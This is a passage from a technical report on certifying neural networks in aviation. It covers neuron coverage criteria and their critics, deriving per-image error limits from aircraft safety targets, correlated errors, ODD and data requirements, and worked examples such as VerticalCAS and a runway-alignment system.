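Sun and colleagues modelled their coverage criteria on MC/DC, treating a unit in one layer as a decision and the units feeding it from the previous layer as its conditions. The version closest to MC/DC, called sign-sign coverage, requires two inputs between which one unit switches on or off, the others in its layer do not switch, and a chosen unit in the next layer also switches. In three other versions, a large enough change in a unit's value replaces switching in the first layer, the second or both. The criteria can also apply to groups of units.

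The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a unit that stays on can still change its value. In one of the paper's examples, a unit computes 2*a* − 7*b* + *c*, where *a*, *b* and *c* are the outputs of three units in the previous layer. The first input gives *a* = 0.4 and zero for the others, so the sum is 0.8 and the unit is on. The second gives *b* = 2 and zero for the others, so the sum is −14 and the unit is off. The paper's definition treats *b* as on both times, so only *a* counts as having switched, and the pair of inputs satisfies the criterion for *a*. But setting only *a* to zero would have left the sum at 0, which still counts as on, so the change in *b* switched the unit off. In the spoiler rule, a condition that stays true cannot affect the outcome in this way.

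Four tests, at −1, 0, 1 and 1.91, are enough to apply this approach to the |*x*| network, just as four were enough for the spoiler rule's three conditions. Only the first unit switches between −1 and 0, only the second between 0 and 1, and only the third between 1 and 1.91. The output changes by at least 1 each time, so if the engineers count that as a significant change, the tests satisfy the version that pairs switching with a change in value. All four tests pass, even though the network is still wrong at 2.

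### Whether the measures track errors

Many experiments on network coverage use adversarial examples as the faults to be found. These are inputs altered slightly, often invisibly, to make a network give a wrong answer. Li and colleagues questioned such experiments in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019). In a preliminary study, they found adversarial examples almost everywhere in the finely divided space that the coverage criteria define, while natural images occupied very little of it. They concluded that earlier successes in finding faults probably came from searching for adversarial examples, not from high coverage.

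In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger test. They modified two standard methods of creating adversarial examples by adding a term that encourages more units to activate. Using eight networks for recognising digits, classifying photographs and steering cars, they generated 2,095 test suites with more than 200,000 images. They then calculated how neuron coverage correlated with three properties of the suites, with 64 results for each property.

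| Property of the test suite | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation with coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Detects defects (the altered images fool the network) | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Contains natural-looking images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Produces a balanced range of outputs | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Part of the negative effect may come from the method, because the added term pulls the units' outputs towards the average for their layer, which competes with the aim of fooling the network. The researchers warn against using neuron coverage as a target for generating tests, though they do not call it useless. Gay and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about MC/DC in ordinary avionics code.

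Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, studied the effect of retraining networks on tests generated for coverage. According to a summary in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), coverage rose but the networks' quality did not, and the coverage-driven tool was less effective than a standard adversarial method.

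*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) is closer to aviation because the networks it tested included TaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images. It found that many of the measures were not sensitive to a test suite's variety or its ability to find defects. Youcheng Sun, first author on the MC/DC-inspired criteria, co-wrote the paper.

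The measures have some defenders. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) found that structural measures complement non-structural ones, which do not depend on the network's individual units. Researchers also continue to propose and study new versions. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still starts from the comparison with program statements, and distinguishes tests that reach a unit's main range of activity from tests that reach its boundaries. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) critically reviews a newer criterion that considers whole layers and the distribution of their outputs.

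None of these experiments compared coverage with errors in real operation, and fooling a network with altered images is different from a runway finder failing in rain. The experiments give no good reason to rely on the existing measures, but they do not rule out a better one. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) objects more generally that high neuron coverage shows that the tests exercised features the network learned in training, which may only mean that the test images have the same biases as the training images. A runway finder trained on summer images may have no unit that responds to snow, so no inactive unit would reveal that snow was missing from the tests. Coverage of ordinary code can also miss a situation the programmer overlooked, but in that case an independent written requirement may still reveal the omission.

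### How the industry described the gap

By 2020, aerospace companies and regulators had documented much of this. An AVSI report explained that conventional assurance depends on engineers being able to see how each part of the design relates to a requirement. Machine learning removes that ability, so the report called existing guidance necessary but insufficient.

SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), the Statement of Concerns associated with the joint EUROCAE and SAE work, reviewed whether current software, hardware and system standards are compatible with machine learning and outlined what a new standard would need to contain.

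According to Cofer, full coverage of a neural network is too easy to achieve, and it cannot detect unintended behaviour or reveal missing requirements or insufficient data. Cofer also called DO-178C's traceability objectives irrelevant to a network, because neither the weights nor the individual lines of inference code represent design choices that can be traced to specific requirements.

This loss matters less for some components than for others. Cofer proposed starting at level D, where testing involves neither structural coverage nor low-level requirements, and treating the network as a black box. Cofer also considered higher levels, even level A, possible for small networks with a few numerical inputs, where engineers could test the whole range very densely or use mathematical proof. Testing the |*x*| network at steps of 0.01 takes 401 tests and exposes the error. At the same resolution,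 a network with five inputs would need about 10 trillion tests. Cofer did not expect complex networks, such as those that process images, to meet the objectives for higher levels yet.

The gap also affects the safety assessment, which for software relies on development assurance instead of a failure rate. AVSI found no techniques that provide the same confidence for machine learning, and warned that a learned component will sometimes make errors. If so, a safety assessment that leaves out the component's error rate misses part of the risk.

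## From an aircraft safety target to an error rate for the model

To include a learned component's errors in the safety assessment, engineers need a probabilistic requirement that limits how often the component may be wrong. Ordinary software requirements instead state the correct output for each input.

To derive an error rate for the model, engineers start from a failure condition and its permitted probability per flight hour. They decide what share of that probability to allot to the learned component, then convert the share into a limit for each time the aircraft relies on the component, such as during one approach to a runway. Finally, they work out how often the network may be wrong about a single image without exceeding that limit. Every step except the last is ordinary safety practice.

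### The failure condition and the network's share

*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) examines a camera system from the Swiss company Daedalean. One neural network finds the runway, another measures its outline, and conventional software calculates the aeroplane's position from the outline. The team classified failures of the landing guidance for two uses, one in which a pilot flies by eye in daylight and treats the guidance as advice, and one in which the aircraft lands itself.

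| Failure of the landing guidance | Pilot flying | Aircraft landing itself |
|---|---|---|
| Lost, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
| Lost, without a warning | Minor | Hazardous |
| Wrong, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
| Wrong, without a warning | Major | Catastrophic |

As with the sign reader, severity depends on how the aircraft uses the network. It also depends on circumstances outside the aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), written by EASA and Daedalean staff, assesses a camera system that detects other aircraft. It rates an unannounced loss of detection as major when no other aircraft poses a threat and hazardous when one does.

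The network cannot have the whole allowance for a failure condition, because other things can cause the same failure. In Daedalean's system, the guidance would also be wrong if the crew selected the wrong runway or the runway database contained the wrong dimensions. On one of the two test flights, bad data from the database made the guidance slightly wrong. Engineers use a fault tree and considerable judgement to divide the allowance among the possible causes.

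They then allow for exposure:

limit per approach = target per flight hour × network's share ÷ approaches per flight hour

The target for a major failure condition is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. If the model is allotted 10% of that and the aircraft makes one approach every two hours, the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per approach. A long-haul aeroplane that lands once every ten hours would have a limit five times looser for the same manoeuvre, because the target is an average over all flying time.

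### A derivation for a sign reader

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, extends the calculation to single images. The example is an emergency braking system built around a network that recognises "No Entry" signs, similar to the sign reader of Dmitriev and colleagues. Pai considers only the system's warning function, which alerts a pilot who is also supposed to be watching for signs. A missing warning is then a minor failure condition, with a target of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

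Engineers who assessed an earlier version of the system allowed the network to miss signs at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, a tenth of the total allowed for a four-hour flight. They expected an average flight to encounter two such signs, so they halved the rate to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. Pai keeps this figure as the limit for one taxi operation in which a sign is present.

The system collects 12 successive results and confirms a sign if enough of them are detections, in any order, so the network does not have to recognise the sign in every image. The number 12 comes from the time available. An aeroplane taxiing at 30 knots covers about 46 metres during a pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 while braking. If the camera can pick out a sign from 85 metres, that leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for the network to produce the 12 results.

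Suppose the system needs six detections out of 12. It then fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more images. If the network misses it in each image with probability *p*, and each miss is independent of the others, the probability of failure follows the binomial formula:

P(failure) = sum, for *i* from 7 to 12, of C(12, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ

C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose the *i* missed images from the 12. The result equals the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124. Pai rounds this down to a requirement of 0.1, where the formula gives 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit.

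| Part of the system | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Warning function | Malfunctions at most 10⁻³ times per flight hour |
| Sign-reading component | Fails to confirm a sign at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ times per taxi operation |
| Confirmation logic | Confirms a sign after at least 6 detections in 12 images |
| Network, true rate | Misses the sign in at most 12.4% of images that contain one |
| Network, rate measured in testing | Misses the sign in at most 10% of images that contain one |

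The result looks surprisingly lenient. A network that misses one sign in ten seems to satisfy a limit of one failure in 5,000, because the voting rule compensates for most of the misses.

Putting the network in a fault tree at all is a departure from practice, since the recommended method gives probabilities only to hardware failures. Pai justifies it by defining the network's failure probability as the total probability of all the images that it gets wrong:

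P(wrong) = sum, over all possible images *x*, of P(*x*) × [1 if the network is wrong about *x*, otherwise 0]

This figure, like any frozen network's error rate, depends on which images the camera captures, so it changes if the airline starts flying to snowier airports.

### What happens if errors are not independent

The binomial formula treats each image as an independent trial. Pai acknowledges that this is wrong for a camera, because successive images show nearly the same scene and the network responds to similar images in similar ways.

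An invented example shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose a runway finder is allowed to cause at most 10⁻⁵ failures per flight hour, and the aeroplane makes one approach per hour. Each approach lasts 60 seconds and the camera takes 10 images a second, so the network processes 600 images per approach.

If a single bad image is enough to cause the failure, the 10⁻⁵ allowance must be divided across the 600 images, which gives a limit of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ per image. Demonstrating this would take well over a hundred million independent test images.

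Now suppose that a filter ignores brief errors, so the failure needs ten bad images in a row. A run of ten can begin at the first image or at any of the next 590, provided the image before it was good. If errors are independent, the probability of such a run is at most

*p*¹⁰ × [1 + 590 × (1 − *p*)]

At *p* = 0.17, this comes to about 10⁻⁵. The network may be wrong about one image in six.

Finally, suppose the network gets whole approaches right or wrong, for example because it cannot recognise a particular runway. Every bad approach then contains 600 bad images in a row, so the filter does not help. The network must therefore fail on no more than one approach in 100,000, which is the limit the calculation started with.

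The permitted error rate per image varies by seven orders of magnitude across these cases, even though the aircraft, hazard and target are the same. The independent case permits by far the highest rate, but it is also the least likely to apply to a camera.

### How long real errors last

Cima and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error in a sequence of images. An isolated error, such as missing the runway in a single frame, does not make an error on the next image more likely. The other kind occurs in conditions that the network handles badly, perhaps because few training images covered them. These errors come in sequences, and an average over all conditions can hide them.

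Using Daedalean's data, Balduzzi and colleagues estimated how far apart in time two images must be before the errors in the measured runway outline are uncorrelated. Averaged over the approaches in the training set, the gap was between 2.7 and 3.5 seconds, depending on the part of the outline. On one approach from the validation set, it was 6 seconds for one of the angles. At 10 images per second, ten images span only one second, so a filter that waits for ten bad images would often be counting a single error repeatedly.

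In the invented example, suppose that errors come in blocks of exactly three seconds. The approach has 20 blocks, and one bad block is enough to cause the failure. The error rate can then be at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ per block, which is also the limit on the fraction of images with errors. This limit is more than 300,000 times stricter than the 0.17 allowed when errors were assumed to be independent. Real errors do not come in blocks of equal length, but a correction of roughly this size is hard to avoid.

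Some of Daedalean's errors lasted longer than a few seconds. The team left one runway out of its error statistics because the network's errors there were biased, most likely for lack of training data. Including that runway would have shifted the calculated glide path up or down, and a filter cannot remove an offset that is the same in every image.

The system's false detections showed the same pattern. The system mistakes something else for a runway only if the network reports it several times in succession in places that line up. Balduzzi and colleagues show that this is very unlikely if the false reports are scattered at random over the image. If one image in ten contains a false report and the reports have to fall within the same 1% of the picture, the probability of five in a row is at most 10⁻¹⁵. But on the test flights, the network took real objects for runways, as it might with a stretch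 of road, and it would go on doing so for as long as the object was in view.

Their calculation for losing track of a runway also assumes that misses in successive images are independent. They made this assumption for simplicity and say a complete assessment would have to correct it. With misses in 10% of images over five minutes, the probability of losing the runway is 0.016 if the tracker gives up after five misses in a row, but only 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ if it gives up after ten, so five extra images appear to make the system 100,000 times more reliable. The figures fit a rate of about six images a second, at which ten images last 1.7 seconds, less than the correlation time that the team measured. They measured it on the network that traces the outline, not the one that finds the runway, so it does not prove that misses are correlated too, but it makes the second figure very hard to believe. Waiting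 for more misses also means that the system has to extrapolate the runway's position for longer if the network doesn't find it again.

A network with a low average error rate can still exceed the failure limit. Suppose a network is wrong on about 1% of images at random, but also fails throughout one approach in 10,000, when the sun is low over the runway. Its overall error rate is about 1.01%, far below the 17% that seemed to be allowed. The random errors almost never occur ten in a row, but the low-sun approaches cause a failure with probability 10⁻⁴, ten times the limit.

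### Can the sign reader's requirement be saved?

Pai argues that the independence assumption does not invalidate the sign reader's requirements, because engineers use it only to set them. To check whether the system meets them, engineers must test it on real sequences of images, with whatever dependence those contain.

This works for the component but not for the network alone. Suppose the network misses 10% of signs in every one of their 12 images and always recognises the rest. It meets the requirement of at most 10% missed images, but the component fails at one sign in ten, 500 times more often than its limit allows. Engineers would discover this only by testing the component against its own limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ failures per taxi operation, which does not assume independence. The 10% figure is a useful target for training the network, but meeting it is little evidence of safety unless the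 component also passes.

Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, make a comparable derivation for whole approaches. Their example limits for an autonomous aircraft include 10⁻⁴ per approach for failing to detect the runway, which they class as major. They treat the model as a black box with a single failure probability over its operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which it is meant to work, and weight each condition by how often the aircraft will meet it. A limit per approach is harder to test because each approach yields one result instead of hundreds, but it doesn't depend on a guess about how errors cluster.

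### Why the usual performance scores are not safety requirements

Developers usually describe a network's quality with standard scores:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all answers that are right.
- **Precision** is the share of reported objects that are really there.
- **Recall** is the share of real objects that the network reports.
- **Mean average precision** summarises precision across all levels of recall for each kind of object, and then averages over the kinds.

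A useless network can have high accuracy. If only 1% of images contain a runway, a network that never reports one is 99% accurate.

Precision depends on how many real objects the test images contain. Suppose a network finds every runway and reports a false one in 0.1% of images without a runway. On a test set with equal numbers of images with and without runways, its precision is 99.9%. In an hour of flight at 10 images a second, with a runway in view only during one 60-second approach, it would report about 35 false runways. A safety limit has to be expressed as errors per hour or per approach, because that is how the hazard arises.

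Precision and recall also trade off against each other. A detection network gives each possible object a score, and engineers choose the threshold above which the system reports it. A higher threshold means fewer false detections and more missed runways. Daedalean's team preferred to avoid misses and gives that choice as one reason for the false detections on its test flights. Which error to prefer depends on the hazards each one creates. Mean average precision is not enough to make this choice because it combines the results for every threshold, and the aircraft uses only one.

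The scores also ignore how large an error is. An object detector usually gets credit if its box overlaps the labelled box by more than a fixed amount, and smaller errors are not counted. A pilot needs to know how far the aeroplane is from the position the system reports, and the same error in the image can produce very different errors in position. In Daedalean's system, distance, altitude and glide slope were very robust to the network's errors when the aeroplane was lined up within a kilometre of the runway, but the lateral position became sensitive to one of the measured angles when the aeroplane was far off to the side.

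The scores also don't measure whether anyone would notice the error. A miss lowers recall by the same amount whether it triggers a warning or goes unnoticed, but during an automatic landing, a miss with a warning can be minor and an unnoticed one hazardous.

A standard score can still express a safety requirement if engineers derive its value from a hazard. Pai's limit of 10% missed images is equivalent to a recall of at least 0.9 on images that contain a sign. Recall is appropriate because the hazard is a missed sign, and 0.9 comes from the target for that hazard. The same value would not support a safety argument if a developer had chosen it because it seemed like a good score.

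### False precision

One objection to this arithmetic is that it makes guesses look like measurements. The committee behind DO-178C refused to assign failure rates to software, and a network's error rate is in some ways less reliable than the rates the committee rejected, since it depends on a mix of operating conditions that nobody knows exactly. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) treats probabilistic assessment as a main challenge for the safety analysis of learned systems, and notes that safety engineers and machine-learning researchers often define the key concepts of probability differently. A "probability of error" taken from a test report may therefore be the wrong quantity to use in the fault tree.

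Pai's example offers some support for the objection, because its three-decimal precision is hard to defend. The earlier assessment of the braking system used a different approximation, the Poisson distribution, and required five detections instead of six. It set a limit of 0.19 on the fraction of images missed, for which the binomial formula gives a failure probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴, double the component's limit. Pai also sets a "tolerable miss ratio" of 0.187 for each group of 12 images, which allows two misses but not three. A network with a 10% chance of missing each image, independently, would meet the 10% limit but exceed that ratio in about 11% of groups.

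Pai's omissions matter more than the exact figures. Pai assumes that nothing in view could be mistaken for a "No Entry" sign and that the camera and image processing work properly, and leaves false detections to later work. Pai admits that leaving out false detections makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be.

The best reply is that leaving the number out would be worse, since a fault tree without it amounts to assuming that the network never fails. A written limit also gives testers a claim they can try to refute, and calculating it requires engineers to state their assumptions about exposure, shares and dependence, which others can then challenge. Pai adds that the example has a single channel with no backup, so the allotted limits are stricter than a system with redundancy would need.

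This reply is convincing for limits per approach or per sign, which follow from the target by simple division once the engineers have agreed on the network's share. The reply is much weaker for limits per image, where an assumption about dependence can change the limit by a factor of a million. Even with a sound limit, it is still unclear how much evidence a manufacturer needs to show that the network meets it. Agogino and colleagues left open how much would be enough for a component of a given criticality. According to Durand and colleagues, EASA considers an estimate of the failure probability necessary but not sufficient.

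## Requirements for the operating conditions and the data

A learned component's error rate means little without a statement of the conditions it will meet. For example, a runway finder might fail on 0.1% of approaches in clear daylight and 5% in rain at dusk. Its overall failure rate would be about 0.15% for an airline that makes 1% of its approaches in rain at dusk and the rest in clear daylight, and about 0.6% for an airline that makes 10% in rain at dusk. A test set with no images of rain at dusk would give an estimate of 0.1% for both airlines.

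### Writing an operational design domain

Engineers state the operating conditions in the operational design domain (ODD). A useful ODD gives the parameters that describe the conditions, each parameter's range, how often its values occur, and what happens outside the range. This table shows part of an invented ODD for the runway finder.

| Parameter | Range | How often | Response outside the range |
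|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | 0.5 to 5 km | Spread evenly over each approach | Aircraft ignores the output |
| Visibility | 2 km or more | Below 5 km on 3% of approaches | Crew may not switch the system on |
| Runway surface | Dry or wet, no snow | Wet on 15% of approaches | Airline does not use the system on that runway |
| Angle between the sun and the camera's line of sight | 10° or more | Below 20° on 2% of approaches | System disconnects with a warning |

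Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center observe in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026) that an operational design domain (ODD) is often just a list of conditions. Engineers also need to know how often each condition occurs to combine the error rates for separate conditions into the overall rate that the safety assessment needs.

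The frequency of each parameter on its own is not enough, because conditions can be correlated. If visibility is below 5 km on 3% of approaches and the runway is wet on 15%, then, assuming independence, both would occur on 0.45% of approaches. But rain causes much of the poor visibility and also wets the runway, so the true figure could be close to 3%.

Setting the limits of the operating ranges is a safety decision. Excluding sun angles below 10° removes the images that the network probably handles worst and improves its error rate, but it also makes the system unavailable on those approaches. This is a minor loss for a pilot flying by eye, but an aircraft that lands itself needs another way to continue.

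### From operating conditions to data requirements

The ODD determines what the training, validation and test data must contain. The number of images for each condition matters more than the total. The Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) studied a network that finds dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft. The French testing laboratory LNE, Airbus Protect and the software company Numalis carried out the project for EASA from 2022 to 2024. Project slides published by EASA (2024) list 522 test images for dents but only three for lightning strikes. The target was 95% accuracy, but with three images the measured accuracy on lightning damage can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

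The labels also need an accuracy requirement. When the MLEAP team ran an error-finding tool on a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, it flagged 120 probable labelling errors, or 0.2%. Pai's limit for the sign-reading component is one failure in 5,000, which is ten times smaller. If a component met that limit, most of its apparent errors in a test could be labelling mistakes. Labelling mistakes can also hide errors. If the people who label both the training and test images consistently put the runway's edge in the wrong place, the network learns their mistake and the test counts it as correct.

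The MLEAP slides define a data set as complete if it sufficiently covers the whole ODD, and as representative if its key characteristics have a distribution similar to that in the intended application. These aims conflict. A representative sample of 10,000 approaches would contain about 200 with the sun below 20°, and perhaps none that combine low sun, a wet runway and poor visibility. Adding such approaches makes the set more complete but less representative, and distorts the overall error rate. Engineers can correct this by measuring the error rate for each condition separately and weighting the results by the frequencies in the ODD, but any mistake in the frequencies carries over into the result.

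The test data must also be independent of the development data. The 600 images from one approach are nearly identical to their neighbours, so randomly dividing single images would test the network on scenes it had practically seen. Engineers have to keep all images from the same approach, and preferably from the same airport, in the same set. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* that knowledge of the data can bias testers as well as developers, because testers who have seen the development data may be inclined to pass or fail the network. They would accept shared data only if the test set captured the operating conditions completely, which they consider unattainable when conditions vary continuously.

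Finally, the data need configuration control, meaning a record of exactly which version of the images, labels and processing steps produced each result. Paul and colleagues, for example, use software that crops the sky and the aeroplane's nose out of each runway image, converts it to grey, divides it into 128 boxes and averages the 16 brightest pixels in each. The network receives only these 128 averages. The test results would no longer apply to the installed system if the aircraft's computer processed images even slightly differently, or if the camera were replaced or recalibrated.

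### Tracing a test result back to a requirement

For a neural network, the recorded links from requirements to tests have to leave out the weights. Engineers can connect a system requirement to the operational design domain (ODD) parameters it depends on, each parameter to a data requirement, each data requirement to particular images, and those images to test results. A reviewer who sees that the network missed the runway in three of 400 approaches with low sun can then find the images, their labels, the reason for testing 400 such approaches and the hazard behind the test. The reviewer cannot tell from these links why the network missed the runway in those three approaches.

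The links are also useful when a requirement is missing. Suppose the three runways had something in common that the ODD doesn't mention, such as tyre rubber covering the painted markings. The engineers would add a parameter for worn markings, estimate how often they occur, collect more images and retrain the network. They would also report the new requirement to the people doing the safety assessment, as with any derived requirement. The images that revealed the problem would have influenced the design, so the engineers would need a new test set. Each discovery of this kind uses up test data, which doesn't happen in conventional testing.

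### Covering the ODD instead of the code

Engineers can measure how much of the ODD their tests have exercised, just as they measure structural coverage for code. They divide each parameter's range into intervals, or bins, and each combination of one bin per parameter forms a cell. A cell is covered if at least one test falls inside it.

The number of cells grows very quickly with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with ten bins each give 10¹⁰ cells, and a camera taking ten images a second would need about 32 years to produce one image for each. A less demanding target is to cover every combination of bins for each pair of parameters. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations, or 4,500 in total. Each image covers 45 of them, so a few hundred well-chosen images can cover them all. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for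 Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that EASA anticipates pairwise coverage in its guidance.

MC/DC similarly reduces the number of tests needed for logical decisions. Pairwise coverage can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as low sun, a wet surface and worn markings. Ten parameters have 120,000 three-way combinations, and 300 images spread at random over the ODD would have about a 26% chance of including any particular one.

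Covering a cell is also weaker evidence than executing a line of code. For example, the absolute-value network was wrong for inputs above 1.915. If its input range from −2 to 2 is divided into ten bins, the last one runs from 1.6 to 2, and a single test at a random point in that bin has about a 21% chance of exposing the error. One random test per bin would therefore achieve full coverage but usually miss the error. Narrower bins improve the chance of finding it but increase the number of cells.

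### What full coverage would take for VerticalCAS

VerticalCAS is a research system in which neural networks advise a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. Its networks have only a few numerical inputs, which makes the networks suitable for formal proof. Stefani and colleagues used these inputs as the ODD.

| Input | Range | Bins in the full grid | Bins after simplification |
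|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude difference | ±1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | ±3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical speed | ±3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | Nine possibilities | 9 | 1 |
| **Total cells** | | **55,296,000** | **192,000** |

They then removed cells that could not lead to a conflict, defined as the aircraft passing within 100 feet of each other vertically. An aeroplane climbing or descending at 3,200 feet per minute covers about 53 feet per second, so with *t* seconds left the largest altitude difference that could still produce a conflict is

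*h*(*t*) = 100 + 53 × *t* feet, up to the ODD's limit of 1,500 feet

With ten seconds left, for example, only differences up to about 630 feet matter. The team also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, leaving 76,416 cells.

Earlier simulations had produced 1.97 million rows of data, but they reached only 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, and only 2,001 (2.62%) of the 76,416 that remain after the method discards irrelevant cells. More than two-thirds of the cells they reached were therefore irrelevant. The simulations were not designed to cover the ODD, so the low figure is not a criticism of them, but it shows that the size of a data set is a poor guide to its coverage. The method also lists the empty cells, which engineers can turn into new scenarios, much as they would write another test to fill a gap in code coverage.

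The team describes the reduction to 76,416 cells as conservative because it removes only cells that are provably infeasible or non-critical. Two of the steps look less conservative. Fixing the intruder's vertical speed and ignoring the previous advice cut the number of cells by a factor of 288, even though the network uses both inputs and may respond differently when they change. Removing cells in which the aircraft are moving apart assumes that the network gives sensible advice there. A network that told a descending aeroplane to climb into the traffic above it would create a danger in cells that have been excluded from testing.

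Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that coverage shows only that a region was tested, not that the network behaves correctly there, and that their method does not measure coverage of the network's internal features. The method also does not apply to categorical parameters with no natural order.

### Checking the proportions

The follow-up study measured representativeness for the same vertical system and for a horizontal one that advises turns. The first step is to choose a target distribution for each parameter. The researchers prefer to base it on real operational data, then on data from a representative simulation, then on a physically reasonable assumption such as a uniform distribution, and finally on expert judgement. If none of these is available, the parameter needs further investigation.

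They compare the data with the target using two measures. If P(*x*) is the target share of bin *x* and Q(*x*) is its share of the data, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

D = sum, over all bins *x*, of P(*x*) × log(P(*x*) / Q(*x*))

The first measure is zero when the distributions match and rises sharply when the data leave out something the target contains. The researchers rate values below 0.05 as excellent and 0.5 or more as a fail. The second measure, Cramér's V, is the square root of the chi-squared statistic divided by the number of samples. For this measure, they rate values below 0.1 as excellent and 0.4 or more as a fail. These thresholds are the researchers' guidance, not regulatory limits.

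The table gives results for five of the eight parameters.

| Parameter | Bins with data | Divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude difference (vertical system) | 89.65% | 1.038 | 0.168 |
| Own vertical speed (vertical system) | 64.35% | 1.551 | 0.236 |
| Time to closest approach (vertical system) | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0013 |
| Distance to the intruder (horizontal system) | 100% | 0.024 | 0.021 |
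| Relative heading (horizontal system) | 95.29% | 1.160 | 0.556 |

The data fill almost 90% of the bins for altitude difference but still fail on divergence because they are not in the target proportions. Most lie within 500 feet of zero, while the target spreads out to 2,800 feet. However, the target was an expert's assumption, and the researchers concede that real encounters probably do cluster around small altitude differences. The failure may therefore reflect a poor target as much as poor data.

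The published values of V also look about ten times too small. For small mismatches, V² should be roughly twice the divergence, so a divergence of 0.024 for distance implies a V of about 0.22, not the published 0.021. The discrepancy would be explained if the calculation also divided the chi-squared statistic by 99, the number of bins minus one, which the paper's formula does not do. Without that division, the altitude difference would have a V of about 1.7 and fail clearly on both measures.

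The researchers rejected the ordinary chi-squared test, which EASA's guidance mentions, because it flags negligible differences as significant when the sample is large. In their data, it rejected even the distribution of the time to closest approach, which is almost perfectly uniform. They also checked each parameter separately, not in combination, so their method could pass a data set with the right amounts of rain and dusk but no rain at dusk.

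### What MLEAP found about checking data

MLEAP looked for methods that a manufacturer could use to show that a dataset is complete and representative. Its researchers reviewed more than 80 methods and selected about 20 for testing. The final report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), identifies more than fifteen factors that influence these two properties and concludes that none of the tested methods isolates even a subset of them. All the methods need expert interpretation, and the consortium found none sufficient on its own.

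The team enlarged its set of aircraft-damage images with altered copies of existing photographs (data augmentation). In a plot that reduced each image to a few numbers, the enlarged set was denser but covered a smaller area, which the team interpreted as better completeness and worse representativeness. Neuron coverage followed the same trend on the original and enlarged sets, and the team concluded that the network was not learning from the additions. To compare what people said in recorded speech, the team tried four ways of converting the audio into numbers, but none captured meaning.

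The consortium recommends using the ODD to specify in advance what the data should contain, then using the trained network's errors to find biases and gaps that the ODD missed. This is sensible, but manufacturers still lack an agreed measure for establishing that a set of camera images is complete. The report expresses the consortium's opinion and does not commit EASA.

### A runway-alignment system at level A

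In a study that the FAA sponsored and published in July 2026, Paul and colleagues connect data requirements to a full safety assessment. They work mainly at GE Aerospace, and their conclusions are not FAA policy. They had previously applied their approach to a level D system and wanted a harder case, so they assumed level A for a hypothetical system that steers an aeroplane to the runway's centreline after touchdown.

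Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a separate perception subsystem. In each subsystem, a filter rejects images unlike the training data, and a neural network calculates the aeroplane's sideways distance from the centreline and the angle of its nose. The flight management system combines the three results and sends commands to the autopilot. The study covers two versions of the system, one with a human who can override the autopilot and one without.

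| Part of the system | Failure condition | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Loss of sideways steering | Catastrophic |
| Whole system | Incorrect sideways steering | Catastrophic |
| Three subsystems together | No correction data | Catastrophic |
| Three subsystems together | Hazardously misleading correction data | Catastrophic |
| One network | Wrong output caused by noise or distortion missing from the training data | Not rated |
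| One network | No output because the filter rejected unfamiliar images | Not rated |

The filter gives no answer when the answer might be wrong. This is an improvement in many systems, but here losing the steering is as severe as steering wrongly. The design depends on the other two cameras still working, but darkness or fog affects all three at once.

The requirements follow the same hierarchy as those for conventional software. The system requirement is that the perception subsystem calculates the angle between the aeroplane and the runway centreline during approach and landing. The high-level software requirement is that the network calculates this angle whenever it receives a filtered image. The low-level requirement concerns the training data, which must include augmentation covering all known non-adversarial variations that can affect the output in the foreseeable operating conditions.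 This is a derived requirement, written because the safety assessment had identified distorted images as a cause of failure.

The flight management system must also announce a failure if all three subsystems disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This requirement was added because a network cannot detect its own error on an ordinary but unfamiliar image. It does not help if all three networks output the same wrong position.

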